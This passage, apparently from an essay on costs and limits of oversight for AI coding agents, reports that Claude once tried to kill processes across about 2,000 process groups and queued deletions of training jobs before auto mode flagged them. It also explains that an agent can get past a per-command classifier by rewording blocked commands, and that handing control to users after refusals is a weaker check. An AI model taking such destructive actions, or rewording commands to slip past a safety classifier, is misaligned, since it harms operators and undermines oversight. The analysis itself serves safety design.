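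In Cleveland, doctors who repeated a blocked order were blocked again, because the software applied the same fixed rule every time. An agent has a better chance of getting past a classifier that evaluates each command separately, because the classifier may allow a reworded version of a command it blocked.

Claude Code's fallback limits repeated attempts by handing control to the user after three refusals in a row, but the user may be a weaker check than the classifier. Anthropic's testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked. If a tenth of blocked harmful actions led to such a handover and users approved 85% of those, $g$ would be 8.5%. Users may well be more careful after an unusual interruption than during a stream of routine prompts, and it could help to tell them in the prompt that the classifier had refused similar actions.

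### Disasters too rare to estimate

Every formula depends on $p$, which nobody knows for the worst outcomes. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Such an incident may happen once in millions of actions, or much more often for certain kinds of work.

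Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 and blocking a valid action costs 10. Allowing the action has a lower expected cost than blocking it only if the risk of disaster is below about 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, a company would need about 300,000 similar actions without a disaster. After 10,000 safe actions, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would make the expected cost of allowing the action 300, so that record wouldn't settle whether to allow or block it.

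People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compared how three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, all played by a language model, judged the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than that, but part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, and a better estimate of $p$ would not resolve that part.

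Averages can also understate the importance of a loss that a company couldn't survive. The formulas treat a certain loss of 10 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 as equal, but a small company might reasonably pay far more than 10 to avoid the larger risk.

When disasters are rare, it is often easier to find out whether an action can be undone than to estimate how likely it is to go wrong. A company can check whether a database has a working backup before it lets an agent delete anything. Making a fresh backup first reduces $H$, so any harmful action that gets through does less damage, including those the check never flags.
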